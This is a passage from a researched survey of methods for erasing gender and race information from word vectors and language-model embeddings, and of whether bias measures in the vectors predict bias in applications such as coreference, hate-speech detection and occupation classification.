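An eraser that is to withstand neural networks has to make the groups alike in every respect, and not only on average. LEOPARD, the method in Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learns a projection onto fewer dimensions in which the groups' whole distributions match. It measures the mismatch by comparing how similar vectors are within each group and between groups:

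mismatch = similarity within group 1 + similarity within group 2 − 2 × similarity between the groups

The similarity of two vectors at distance d is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets the scale. In the example with ±1 and ±3, with σ = 2, the average similarity is 0.80 within the first group, 0.51 within the second and 0.37 between them. The mismatch is 0.80 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.57, even though both groups have a mean of 0. It falls to zero only when the two groups have identical distributions.

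The most effective version applies LEACE first and then LEOPARD. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, out of 300 for GloVe and 768 for biographies encoded by BERT. The table shows how well neural networks predicted the attribute before and after erasure, and how erasure affected the information worth keeping. For the tweets, the "race" label indicates whether the writing is in African American or Standard American English.

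| Data | Dimensions kept | Attribute accuracy | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 125 | 100% → 51.8% | Word similarity score 0.70 → 0.64 |
| Biographies, gender | 150 | 99.4% → 55.9% | Occupation accuracy 80.0% → 65.5% |
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 99.4% → 54.1% | Occupation accuracy 80.0% → 54.1% |
| Tweets, race | 15 | 88.0% → 57.2% | Sentiment accuracy 75.8% → 70.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy for GloVe and the tweets and 53.5% for the biographies. For word vectors, the gender information that INLP left behind can be almost completely removed, though this moderately reduces performance on word similarity. The loss is much larger for the biographies, where going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowers gender accuracy by less than two points and occupation accuracy by more than eleven.

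Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, goes beyond projections by training a neural network to transform the vectors and make them statistically independent of the attribute. It does this in many small steps, each designed to preserve other information. Task labels, if available, can guide what is preserved. Akbari and colleagues found that even after the best earlier erasers they tested, an attribute could be predicted 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than by guessing. After Obliviator, accuracy was close to guessing on all their datasets.

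The loss of accuracy on professions depended on the language model that produced the vectors. Obliviator erased gender from the biographies with only a mild loss when it had profession labels and used vectors from DeepSeek, a newer and larger model than BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that much of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and does not necessarily reflect a link in the real world.

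Later work supports them, because a different method reduced the loss of accuracy further on the same task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) proposed an eraser based on an autoencoder, whose compressed vector is the erased representation. The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the vector doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes gender information in the vector. The table gives approximate accuracies for predicting professions at similar levels of erasure. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels, while the autoencoder never used those labels.

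| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy | Professions, autoencoder | Professions, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

With BERT, erasure that reduces gender accuracy to about 56% can therefore now leave occupation accuracy at about 74%, up from 65.5% with LEOPARD and not far below the original 80%.

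Simai and colleagues also prove that their method erases the attribute completely and preserves everything else, provided that the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and gender is independent of all the information worth keeping. The second condition fails in the biographies, where some professions are mostly female and others mostly male. In simulations, small departures from independence did only a little damage.

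On real data, researchers infer that an attribute has been erased when the classifiers they try fail to recover it, and such evidence has misled them before. Ravfogel and colleagues describe earlier methods that trained a network to hide an attribute from an opposing classifier. The attribute seemed gone, but a newly trained classifier of the same design could often recover it.

### When the task itself carries the attribute

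*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proves that some of the conflict between erasure and usefulness is unavoidable. When a task label, such as a person's profession, is associated with the attribute to be erased, no eraser can make the vectors linearly guarded both overall and within each task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task.

Suppose that 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% are surgeons, while 20% of the men are nurses and 80% are surgeons. A linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. Among people in the same profession, it reveals nothing about gender on average. But the women's overall average is 0.9 and the men's is 0.2, so the score is not linearly guarded overall. In general, the difference between the groups is

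β × (average score with the task label − average score without it)

where β is the share of one group that has the label minus the share of the other, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The difference can be zero only if β is zero or the score says nothing about the task.

An eraser can still equalise the overall averages, for example by lowering every woman's score by 0.35 and raising every man's by 0.35.

| Average score | Before | After |
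|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.65 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.35 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −0.35 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0.35 |
| All women | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| All men | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Men now score higher than women in the same profession, so anyone who knows the profession can use the score to infer gender. The score also separates the professions less well, since the gap between female nurses and male surgeons, the two largest groups, has shrunk from 1 to 0.3. This result also applies to SPLICE, and He and colleagues prove a similar one for full statistical independence, the goal of the nonlinear erasers.

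To measure the effect, they used CelebA, the celebrity photographs on which Amini and colleagues trained their face detectors. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and in each pair treated one as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. They turned the photographs into vectors with four pretrained models, applied LEACE, and tried to recover the hidden attribute in new photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, linear classifiers scored only 0.54 to 0.55. Among photographs with the same task label, classifiers that could include neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE left more than nine-tenths of the original leakage within task labels.

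Most of that leakage is nonlinear, so it illustrates the problem of equal averages more than the new theorem. The effect the theorem describes is smaller. With CLIP vectors, a linear classifier that also received the task label scored 0.579 on average, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

Task-conditional LEACE, the remedy He and colleagues propose, equalises the groups' averages separately among people with the task label and among people without it. This requires removing at most two directions, and the resulting eraser does not need task labels to process new vectors. By design, it leaves in place whatever the task label itself reveals about group membership. If most nurses are women, a vector that identifies someone as a nurse will still suggest that the person is a woman.

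The comparison of the two erasers used 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the condition to detect and a chest drain as the attribute to hide. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score on the task from 0.907 to 0.731, while the task-conditional version lowered it only to 0.865. Leakage within each diagnosis was nearly the same, at 0.771 and 0.767, so the task-conditional version preserved more task accuracy but did not improve protection against neural networks. On CelebA, it helped with the most strongly associated pairs, but the benefit over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

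Word vectors have no task labels, but topic can serve as one. Suppose sports words lean male and a linear classifier can still recognise them after erasure. By the same arithmetic, an eraser that hides gender across the whole vocabulary must leave linear traces of it among the sports words, among the other words, or both. Erasing gender within each topic avoids this, but then the topic remains a clue to gender. Hiding gender within the topic of sport would also do little to correct a résumé screener that marks down softball.

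### Correcting an overlap or changing the text

OSCaR, which Dev and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves gender in the vectors and changes only how it relates to another concept. It takes two sets of directions, such as those for gender and occupation, and rotates parts of the space until the two sets are at right angles. If the occupation direction starts at 60 degrees to the gender direction, moving a vector along it also moves the vector half as far towards one gender, and rotating the directions to 90 degrees removes this effect. The method turns some vectors more than others, because rotating the whole space equally would leave the angle unchanged.

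OSCaR is appealing because it can keep "queen" and "king" far apart while reducing the gender associations of occupations. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that it corrects only the overlap between gender and the concept the user names. Correcting occupations doesn't correct sports or hobbies. OSCaR also lacks linear guardedness, because a classifier can still predict gender from the vectors. The method isn't designed to separate "nurse" from "receptionist", so there is little reason to expect it to break up the clusters.

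In 2019, Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words and names in half of the training documents before training the vectors. This method requires lists of word pairs and names, and existing vectors have to be retrained. The clusters weakened but remained, with scores of 0.420 and 0.609 out of 1. INLP reduced the same kind of score to 0.003 on its own set of words.

That doesn't make INLP the better method, because its classifiers learn from labels based on the original bias, which the cluster test also checks. If the male-leaning words are largely about sport and the female-leaning ones about clothing, INLP will remove directions that separate sport from clothing, even if they have nothing to do with gender. Swapping doesn't change the topics of documents, so it may be right to keep some of the clusters that remain.

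But swapping can also leave stereotypes behind. In George and colleagues' sentences with invented words, matching adjectives and nouns appeared together more often than mismatched ones. Swapping the pronouns in a random half of the sentences would make "she" and "he" about equally common with each word, but it wouldn't change which adjectives and nouns appear together. In vectors trained on the swapped text, feminine adjectives could therefore still be near feminine nouns, even though neither would lean towards "she".

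## Whether bias in word vectors predicts harm in applications

Researchers judge erasure by how much of an attribute they can still recover from the vectors. But word vectors affect people only through the systems that use them. This suggests a third position in the dispute, which is to correct the decisions those systems make and leave the vectors unchanged.

### Perception and action

Caliskan and colleagues argued for this position in the 2016 draft of their WEAT paper. They divided an AI system into perception, its model of the world, and action, what it does with that model. Debiasing word vectors changes the perception. They called this "fairness through blindness" and thought it had a limited place.

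Their main reason was that the same association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A program that evaluates job applicants should not use the link between "nurse" and women, but a program that estimates from old job advertisements how many women worked in each role needs it. What counts as prejudice also changes over time and differs between cultures. For example, people attach more stigma to mental illness than to physical illness, and the researchers found the same pattern in word vectors. They asked whether this is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. They also warned that prejudice can return through proxies, although they acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had considered indirect bias.

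Caliskan and colleagues based their idea of a better approach on human behaviour. People hold implicit associations but can act differently because they also learn explicit rules, such as that prejudice is bad. Bryson (2016) similarly argued on her blog that children may absorb bias along with language, but that adults can also teach them that every human being is as important as they are. The researchers wanted AI systems to have some counterpart to this explicit knowledge, but conceded that they had no straightforward algorithm for it. Narayanan's Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, recommends changing "how or whether" a system acts on what it has learned.

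The draft also made the stronger claim that "bias is meaning", so removing bias necessarily damages meaning. In a comment on the blog post, Hal Daumé III objected that "male" may correlate with "doctor" but is not part of what the word means. Bryson replied that saying all bias is meaning might go too far, but that a word's meaning consists of people's expectations about its use. On that definition, deleting any regularity in how people use a word deletes some meaning, whether or not a program ever needs it. In practice, hard debiasing hardly changed the benchmark scores, but those benchmarks don't test for facts such as the share of women in an occupation.

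Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, preferred neutrality in all but special cases, although they wrote that the list of gendered words should ideally suit the application. Both groups accept that the right treatment depends on the use, but they disagree about the default for developers who download a set of vectors without considering bias. A neutral default gives those developers' users some protection, while correcting decisions requires someone to notice the bias and build a fix. But a neutral default could also convince developers that there is nothing left to check.

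Gonen and Goldberg found that a classifier could still recover most words' original gender associations after hard debiasing. This supports the warning about proxies, but it weakens the complaint about blindness, since much of the gender information remains. The case for a neutral default therefore depends on whether changing the vectors changes what systems do.

### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

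The most common test uses coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for this test. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, drawn from a list of 40, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun's gender does not help to identify the person. Each sentence appears once with a male pronoun and once with a female one, so one version fits the stereotype and the other contradicts it. US labour statistics determine which occupations count as stereotypically male or female.

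In half of the sentences, like the one about the physician, only knowledge of the world shows whom the pronoun refers to. The others also contain grammatical clues, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." A system passes if it does equally well on both versions of both types.

The researchers tested three systems. The table shows development-set results for one of them, a neural system that uses GloVe vectors. Scores are F1 (also called the F-score), from 0 to 100. The last column gives the gap for sentences with grammatical clues. A negative gap means the system did better on sentences that contradict the stereotype.

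| Version of the system | Fits stereotype | Contradicts it | Gap | Gap with grammatical clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced by codes | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 16.0 |
| Codes and hard-debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | −0.9 |
| Codes and gender-swapped training text | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | −2.1 |

The paper prints the gap in the second row as 21.3, but the two scores differ by 22.3. Either way, hard debiasing removed most of it. The system improved by about eight points on sentences that contradict the stereotype and lost about six on those that fit it, where the stereotype had been helping. Its score on OntoNotes, the standard collection of ordinary text on which it was trained, stayed at about 66.

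Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text, without changing the vectors, worked slightly better on the harder sentences than debiasing the vectors. This result favours Caliskan and colleagues' view that a system can learn to act fairly on biased vectors, but the two changes worked best together. The training text was itself a source of bias. More than 80% of the people and things it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to include a job title.

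A system can have this kind of bias without using word vectors. The largest gap on the harder sentences, 39.2 points, came from a rule-based system that relies on older lists of how often phrases occur with each gender. In a separate paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger and colleagues (2018) found bias in three publicly available systems. The size of the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

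### When no word in the sentence is gendered

WinoBias suits hard debiasing because it requires a system to connect an occupation with "he" or "she", and hard debiasing equalises those connections. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) introduced a test closer to Gonen and Goldberg's concern. A typical sentence is "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." It contains no gendered word, but "nurse" and "beautiful" both have female associations, so a system may resolve "they" correctly more often than in the same sentence with "doctor" and "nurse" swapped. The test set has 4,096 sentences of each kind.

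Dawkins compared ordinary GloVe vectors with four debiased versions. One of them, RAN, moves gender-neutral words apart when their closeness seems to come from gender. The table shows the gaps on the two tests, with and without gender-swapped training text. WinoBias is scored by F1 and SoWinoBias by the percentage of correct answers.

| Vectors | WinoBias | WinoBias, swapped text | SoWinoBias | SoWinoBias, swapped text |
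|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Hard debiasing removed about three-quarters of the gap on WinoBias but less than a fifth on SoWinoBias. We would expect this if the method corrects a word's relation to "she" and "he" but leaves the relations between neutral words mostly intact.

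INLP had broken up the clusters that worried Gonen and Goldberg, but here it increased the SoWinoBias gap. Swapping the training text reduced the gap to 2.4 points with GN-GloVe but nearly doubled it with hard debiasing. Neither theory of bias predicts this difference. The system also uses vectors from a model called ELMo, which depend on the whole sentence. Dawkins left these unchanged, so they could also introduce stereotypes.

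SoWinoBias also lacks a control. All its adjectives are stereotypically female, and "they" always refers to the second occupation, so a system that tended to link "they" to nurses rather than doctors, whatever the adjective, would show the same gap. Adding sentences with neutral or stereotypically male adjectives would distinguish this tendency from a stereotype about beauty.

Dawkins also used a score similar to WEAT to measure how much closer the female adjectives were to female occupations than to male ones. The difference was 0.064 in GloVe, 0.047 after hard debiasing and 0.017 after INLP. The INLP vectors had the weakest association but produced the largest gap in the system, at least without swapped text.

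### Does a lower WEAT score mean a fairer system?

Five sets of vectors are too few to establish how bias in vectors relates to bias in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained hundreds of models to test this relationship. They argued that research on debiasing embeddings depends on the assumption that less biased vectors lead to less biased applications, and they knew of no earlier work that had confirmed it.

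The researchers made some word vectors less biased than normal and others more biased, so that they could compare many levels of bias. One method changed the text before training. Dropping sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, while dropping sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. They removed less than 5% of the text. The other method, Attract-Repel, edits trained vectors by moving chosen pairs of words closer together and other pairs further apart. To reduce bias, it separates "she" from "housekeeper" and moves "she" closer to "analyst". To increase bias, it does the reverse.

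After each change, the researchers computed WEAT, trained a system on the new vectors and measured the system's bias. They used both word2vec and fastText vectors. The tasks were coreference, tested on WinoBias, and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where they compared tweets aimed at different groups. They measured precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, separately from recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system flags. A gap in precision means the system wrongly censors more of the tweets about one group, and a gap in recall means it misses more of the abuse aimed at one group.

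| Task | Relation between WEAT and application bias |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall; for recall, positive after editing vectors and negative after changing the text |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | No positive correlation; moderate negative one for precision with fastText |
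| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision with word2vec; positive for recall only with fastText after changing the text |

A negative correlation means that vectors with less bias according to WEAT produced a more biased system. No pattern held across all the tasks, or even in most cases within one task. The researchers attribute the erratic results for fastText to the way it builds word vectors from fragments of words. The vector for "childish" includes the vectors for "child" and "ish", so a change to one word also affects others that share its fragments.

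The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because there were fewer data points and the researchers had to rewrite the association tests. In the existing Spanish version, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, like "ciencia" and "novela", which distorts any comparison with male and female words. The researchers balanced the grammatical genders and wrote a new test for bias against migrants, using first names that signal social class.

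Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing, but they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing bias in applications, because it leaves the clusters of stereotyped words in place. Zhao and colleagues' results for coreference conflict with that expectation, since hard debiasing cut the WinoBias gap by about two-thirds.

### Matching the words in both measures

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the correlations were weak because the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics measured different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations, so vectors can associate women with poetry but have no gender bias for "physician".

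They therefore took the words for WEAT from the application's own test data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations and "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. They added a test of racial bias that compared tweets resembling white and African American English. They produced 45 sets of vectors for each comparison, using the same two methods of changing bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations across word2vec and fastText and across precision, recall and F1.

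| Application bias | Words used in WEAT | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Taken from WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| WinoBias | Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | Taken from the tweets | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | Taken from the tweets | −0.23 to 0.24 |

WEAT predicts bias in coreference well when its words match those in the coreference test. The earlier study's general conclusion was therefore too strong for this task, although its advice to test applications directly still holds. A second, classifier-based measure of bias in the vectors correlated more moderately with WinoBias, at 0.56 to 0.67.

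For the matched comparison, Katô and Miyao changed the words in WEAT and also used an expanded version of the WinoBias list to choose which words to make more or less biased. In the unmatched comparison, they altered words about subjects such as mathematics and art, which may have had little effect on how the system treated occupations. The high correlation therefore means that moving occupations towards or away from "he" and "she" changes both measures together. It doesn't mean that every method that lowers the WEAT score will make coreference equally fair.

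A system can also be biased even when its word vectors show no bias on WEAT. With a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, or 10 points on the scale of the earlier tables. One likely source of the gap is the training text, which has too few women in named jobs, since swapping genders in that text reduced bias independently of the vectors.

For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resembles WEAT because both depend on which occupation goes with which pronoun. Whether a tweet is hateful, by contrast, depends on the whole message, so one hateful word isn't enough to classify it.

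The choice of error measure can also hide a relation between bias in word vectors and harm. Suppose a detector associates African American English with hatefulness. It will flag more tweets in that dialect, catching more of the real abuse among them but also raising more false alarms. Recall rises and precision falls, so F1, which combines the two, may barely change. That would explain a weak correlation with F1, but the correlations with precision and recall were also weak.

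### Predicting occupations from biographies

Coreference errors rarely affect anyone's prospects. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) studied a task closer to recruitment, predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the same biographies and used the same measure, the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between how often a program recognises women's true occupations and how often it recognises men's.

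These gaps tended to follow the existing imbalance in each occupation, so using the program could make the imbalance worse. Suppose 15 of 100 surgeons are women, and a recruiter's program recognises 80% of the men and 60% of the women as surgeons. It will find 68 men and 9 women, so women's share falls from 15% of the surgeons to less than 12% of those the recruiter sees. Removing names and pronouns from the biographies reduced the gaps but did not close them, because other words still indicated gender.

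Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi tested debiased vectors on this task in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). They found that standard debiasing could make the classifier more biased by giving it a clearer signal of gender. Hard debiasing removes the gender component from neutral words but leaves it in words such as "she".

For example, a program might add up the vectors in a biography that contains one "she" and 100 neutral words. If "she" has a gender component of 0.6 and each neutral word has one of 0.08 with a random sign, the neutral components will typically add up to about 0.8 in one direction or the other, which is enough to mask the 0.6 from "she". Hard debiasing removes the neutral components, so only the 0.6 remains and the program can read the person's gender from the total.

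When the researchers removed the gender component from every word, including gendered ones, bias fell and accuracy stayed high. So in occupation prediction, the bias came from the gender component that Bolukbasi and colleagues had left in gendered words to preserve their meaning. INLP, which also removes gender from every input, narrowed the gaps on this task too. A program that sorts biographies has little need to distinguish "she" from "he", but a translation program does, which supports the view that the debiasing method has to suit the task.

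### Correcting a classifier with biased name vectors

*What's in a Name?* (2019), by Romanov and colleagues, comes closest to putting Caliskan and colleagues' proposal into practice. It leaves the associations in the vectors and uses them to correct a classifier's decisions. Name vectors reflect gender and race, so if a classifier is more likely to identify surgeons correctly when their names lie in one part of the vector space, it probably favours some social groups over others.

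The method adds a penalty to the classifier's training:

total loss = classification loss + λ × link between names and correct predictions

One version groups the names into clusters and penalises differences between clusters in the average probability that the classifier gives to people's true occupations. The other penalises the covariance between this probability and the name vectors, a measure of how much the two vary together, and so needs no clusters. The user sets the strength of the correction, λ. The classifier needs names only during training, and nobody has to record anyone's race or gender.

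On the biographies, both versions reduced gender and racial bias at the same time, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The penalty relies on social information in the name vectors, so it would not have worked if that information had been erased beforehand.

The method can correct bias only to the extent that names indicate group membership. It gives little protection to a woman whose name is common among men, or to groups whose members have the same names as everyone else. As with the DB-VAE, developers can train without group labels but still need some to check whether the gaps between groups have closed.

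### From test sets to deployed systems

Caliskan and colleagues examined one deployed system, Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to choose. At the time, Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." They also tested the 50 occupations from their study of labour statistics. The translations used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of each occupation's vector predicted the pronoun almost perfectly.

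The translation result does not contradict the weak correlations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found. The vectors predicted which occupations would receive a stereotyped pronoun within one system, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT often failed to predict how much bias different systems would have. The translation result also doesn't show that word vectors caused the stereotyped choices, since the translation system and the vectors could have learned the same stereotypes separately from similar text.

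Artificial sentences such as those in WinoBias can prove that a system is biased, but Zhao and colleagues warn that passing the test doesn't prove a system is unbiased. The sentences also make errors more likely than ordinary text does. When the researchers swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development text, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, so it seldom relied on the stereotype when there were enough other clues. Sun and colleagues defend artificial tests by arguing that machines should avoid such mistakes because people can. That is a fair standard, but the size of a WinoBias gap is still a poor estimate of how often users will encounter an error.

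Even with real biographies, the measured bias depends on who is in the test set. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a classifier on the biographies and tested it on the original mix of people and on two sets with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. They made one balanced set by removing biographies and the other by repeating some. The gaps in true positive rates hardly changed, but the gaps in precision (for example, the share of people the classifier labels as nurses who are nurses) reversed. Precision tended to favour women in mostly female professions on the original set, with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlations on the balanced sets were −0.80 and −0.89.

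An invented example shows how the same classifier can produce both results. In it, 90 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses. The classifier recognises 90% of the female nurses and 80% of the male nurses, and wrongly labels 2% of the other women and 1% of the other men as nurses. The last two columns give its precision.

| Test set | Female nurses | Male nurses | Precision, women | Precision, men |
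|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 82% | 45% |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 70% | 81% |

The original set has so few male nurses that, among men, false "nurse" labels outnumber correct ones. Balancing the set removes this effect and reveals that the classifier is more likely to label a woman a nurse than a man.

Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced sets for measuring bias in a model. But a recruiter's program will be used on the unbalanced population, where more than half of the men it labels as nurses would not be nurses in this example. Developers need the balanced test to learn how the model treats gender, but to estimate how many people the errors will affect, they need figures for the people who will use the system. None of these experiments followed real applicants through a hiring process, where the cut-off score, the recruiter's judgement and who chooses to apply would also affect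 the outcome.

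## Whether the dispute carries over to language models

Word2vec and GloVe give "stick" a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Language models such as BERT and GPT-4 also start with a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, but their layers then mix in information from the surrounding text. By the last layer, "stick" has one vector in "a wooden stick" and another in "let's stick to the plan". Researchers call these vectors contextual embeddings. They make it harder to remove a gender direction and to tell whether the removal has worked.

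### Why a gender direction is harder to define

With static vectors, a program can compute the gender direction from ten pairs of words. In a contextual model, "she" has a different vector in every sentence and at every layer, so a researcher must choose which sentences and which layer to use. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes further choices that vary between studies, such as whether to use the vector of the word itself, the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence, or an average over the whole sentence. Scores depended heavily on these choices, and many published measures disagreed with one another. Delobelle and colleagues recommended testing fairness in the tasks a model performs and avoiding measures based on embeddings.

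Whether a gender component reflects a definition or a stereotype also depends on context. In "she is a nurse", the nurse is a woman, so a female component in the vector for "nurse" may match what the sentence states. In "the nurse arrived", the same component would be a stereotype. Hard debiasing relies on a list of gender-neutral words, which can't distinguish these two cases.

Early measurements suggested that contextual vectors were less biased than static ones. A 2019 study by Basta and colleagues put direct bias at 0.03 for ELMo, an early contextual model, and 0.08 for word2vec, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025). Part of that difference may come from the number of entries in each vector. Random vectors with 1,024 entries, the usual number for ELMo, would score about 0.025, compared with about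 0.05 for random vectors with 300.

### Projecting whole sentences

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to models such as BERT, which take too much computation to retrain whenever someone finds a new bias. They collected sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and other sources, and made a second version of each sentence by replacing words such as "he" with "she". They computed a vector for every sentence, found the main directions in which the male and female versions differed, and removed the components along those directions from new sentence vectors.

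The method assumes that one bias subspace fits all sentences. It also leaves out equalising, because nobody could list every pair of sentences that differ only in gender. Liang and colleagues consider a sentence debiased if its vector is at right angles to the subspace, the kind of definition that Gonen and Goldberg had criticised.

They measured the effect with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which places the words from a WEAT test in bland sentences such as "This is a …" and compares the sentence vectors. On the test of how names associate with career and family, projection changed BERT's effect size from 0.477 to −0.096. But in a version of BERT further trained to classify film reviews, it went from 0.036 to −0.109, which is further from zero.

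Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared this method, which they call SentenceDebias, with INLP and three others. The table shows their results for gender. StereoSet, a crowdsourced test, measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical completion of a sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50% is ideal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The researchers had to calculate it differently for BERT, so its figures can't be compared with GPT-2's.

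| Model | Average SEAT effect size | Stereotype preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.3% | 4.5 |
| BERT with SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.4% | 4.5 |
| BERT with INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-2 with SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| GPT-2 with INLP | 0.119 | 60.2% | 42.5 |

SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's preference for stereotypes more than any other method, but more than doubled the model's perplexity. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing completions at random would score a perfect 50%, so a better bias score may only reflect a worse language model. The two bias measures also gave conflicting results for the original GPT-2, which showed no significant gender bias on SEAT but had the highest StereoSet score in the table.

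Projection was less reliable for race. On a second set of stereotyped sentences, INLP raised BERT's preference for racial stereotypes from 62.3% to 68.0%. After further training, debiased models did about as well as the originals on standard language tasks. Meade and colleagues suggest that this training restores useful information that debiasing had removed, in which case it could also restore gender information.

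The most consistent method, Self-Debias, leaves the vectors unchanged. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt made more likely. It reduced the preference for gender, racial and religious stereotypes in both BERT and GPT-2. The method fits Caliskan and colleagues' proposal to correct a system's behavior and leave its associations in place.

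Training a model further on gender-swapped text gives mixed results. Hossain and colleagues scored BERT's bias by how likely it was to fill a blank with "he" or "she" in sentences about professions, and found that this training reduced the score from 1.27 to 0.08. In Meade and colleagues' survey, the same general approach increased BERT's average SEAT effect size from 0.620 to 0.722. The first score is easier to improve because it measures almost exactly what the swapped text trains the model to do.

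### When context contradicts the stereotype

If contextual models used context well, "plumber" would have a more female vector in "she is a plumber" than in "he is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this in Dutch. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, so that they knew exactly what text it had learned from. They then trained a linear classifier to find a gender direction, using the last-layer vectors of words such as "king" and "queen" in up to 200 contexts each. The classifier distinguished male words from female ones with more than 92% accuracy, even for words left out of its training data.

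The vectors encoded gender in more than one coordinate. A classifier that used only the most informative coordinate had an accuracy of about 77%, but one that used all the others was about as accurate as one that used every coordinate.

Klein and colleagues then generated 5,148 sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether the vector for the job fell on the side of the gender direction that matched the subject. It did in 82.5% of the sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that contradicted it. For female subjects in jobs held mostly by men, the match rate was only 9% when the job word had no female ending.

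Rearranging their accuracies shows the effect of changing only the subject. The table gives the share of job words without a female ending that fell on the male side.

| Type of job | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Held mostly by men | 93% | 91% |
| Held mostly by women | 40% | 40% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference, but the ending of the job word mattered far more. With a female ending, as in "verpleegster" for a female nurse, the vector fell on the female side 97% of the time for mostly female jobs and 83% for mostly male ones.

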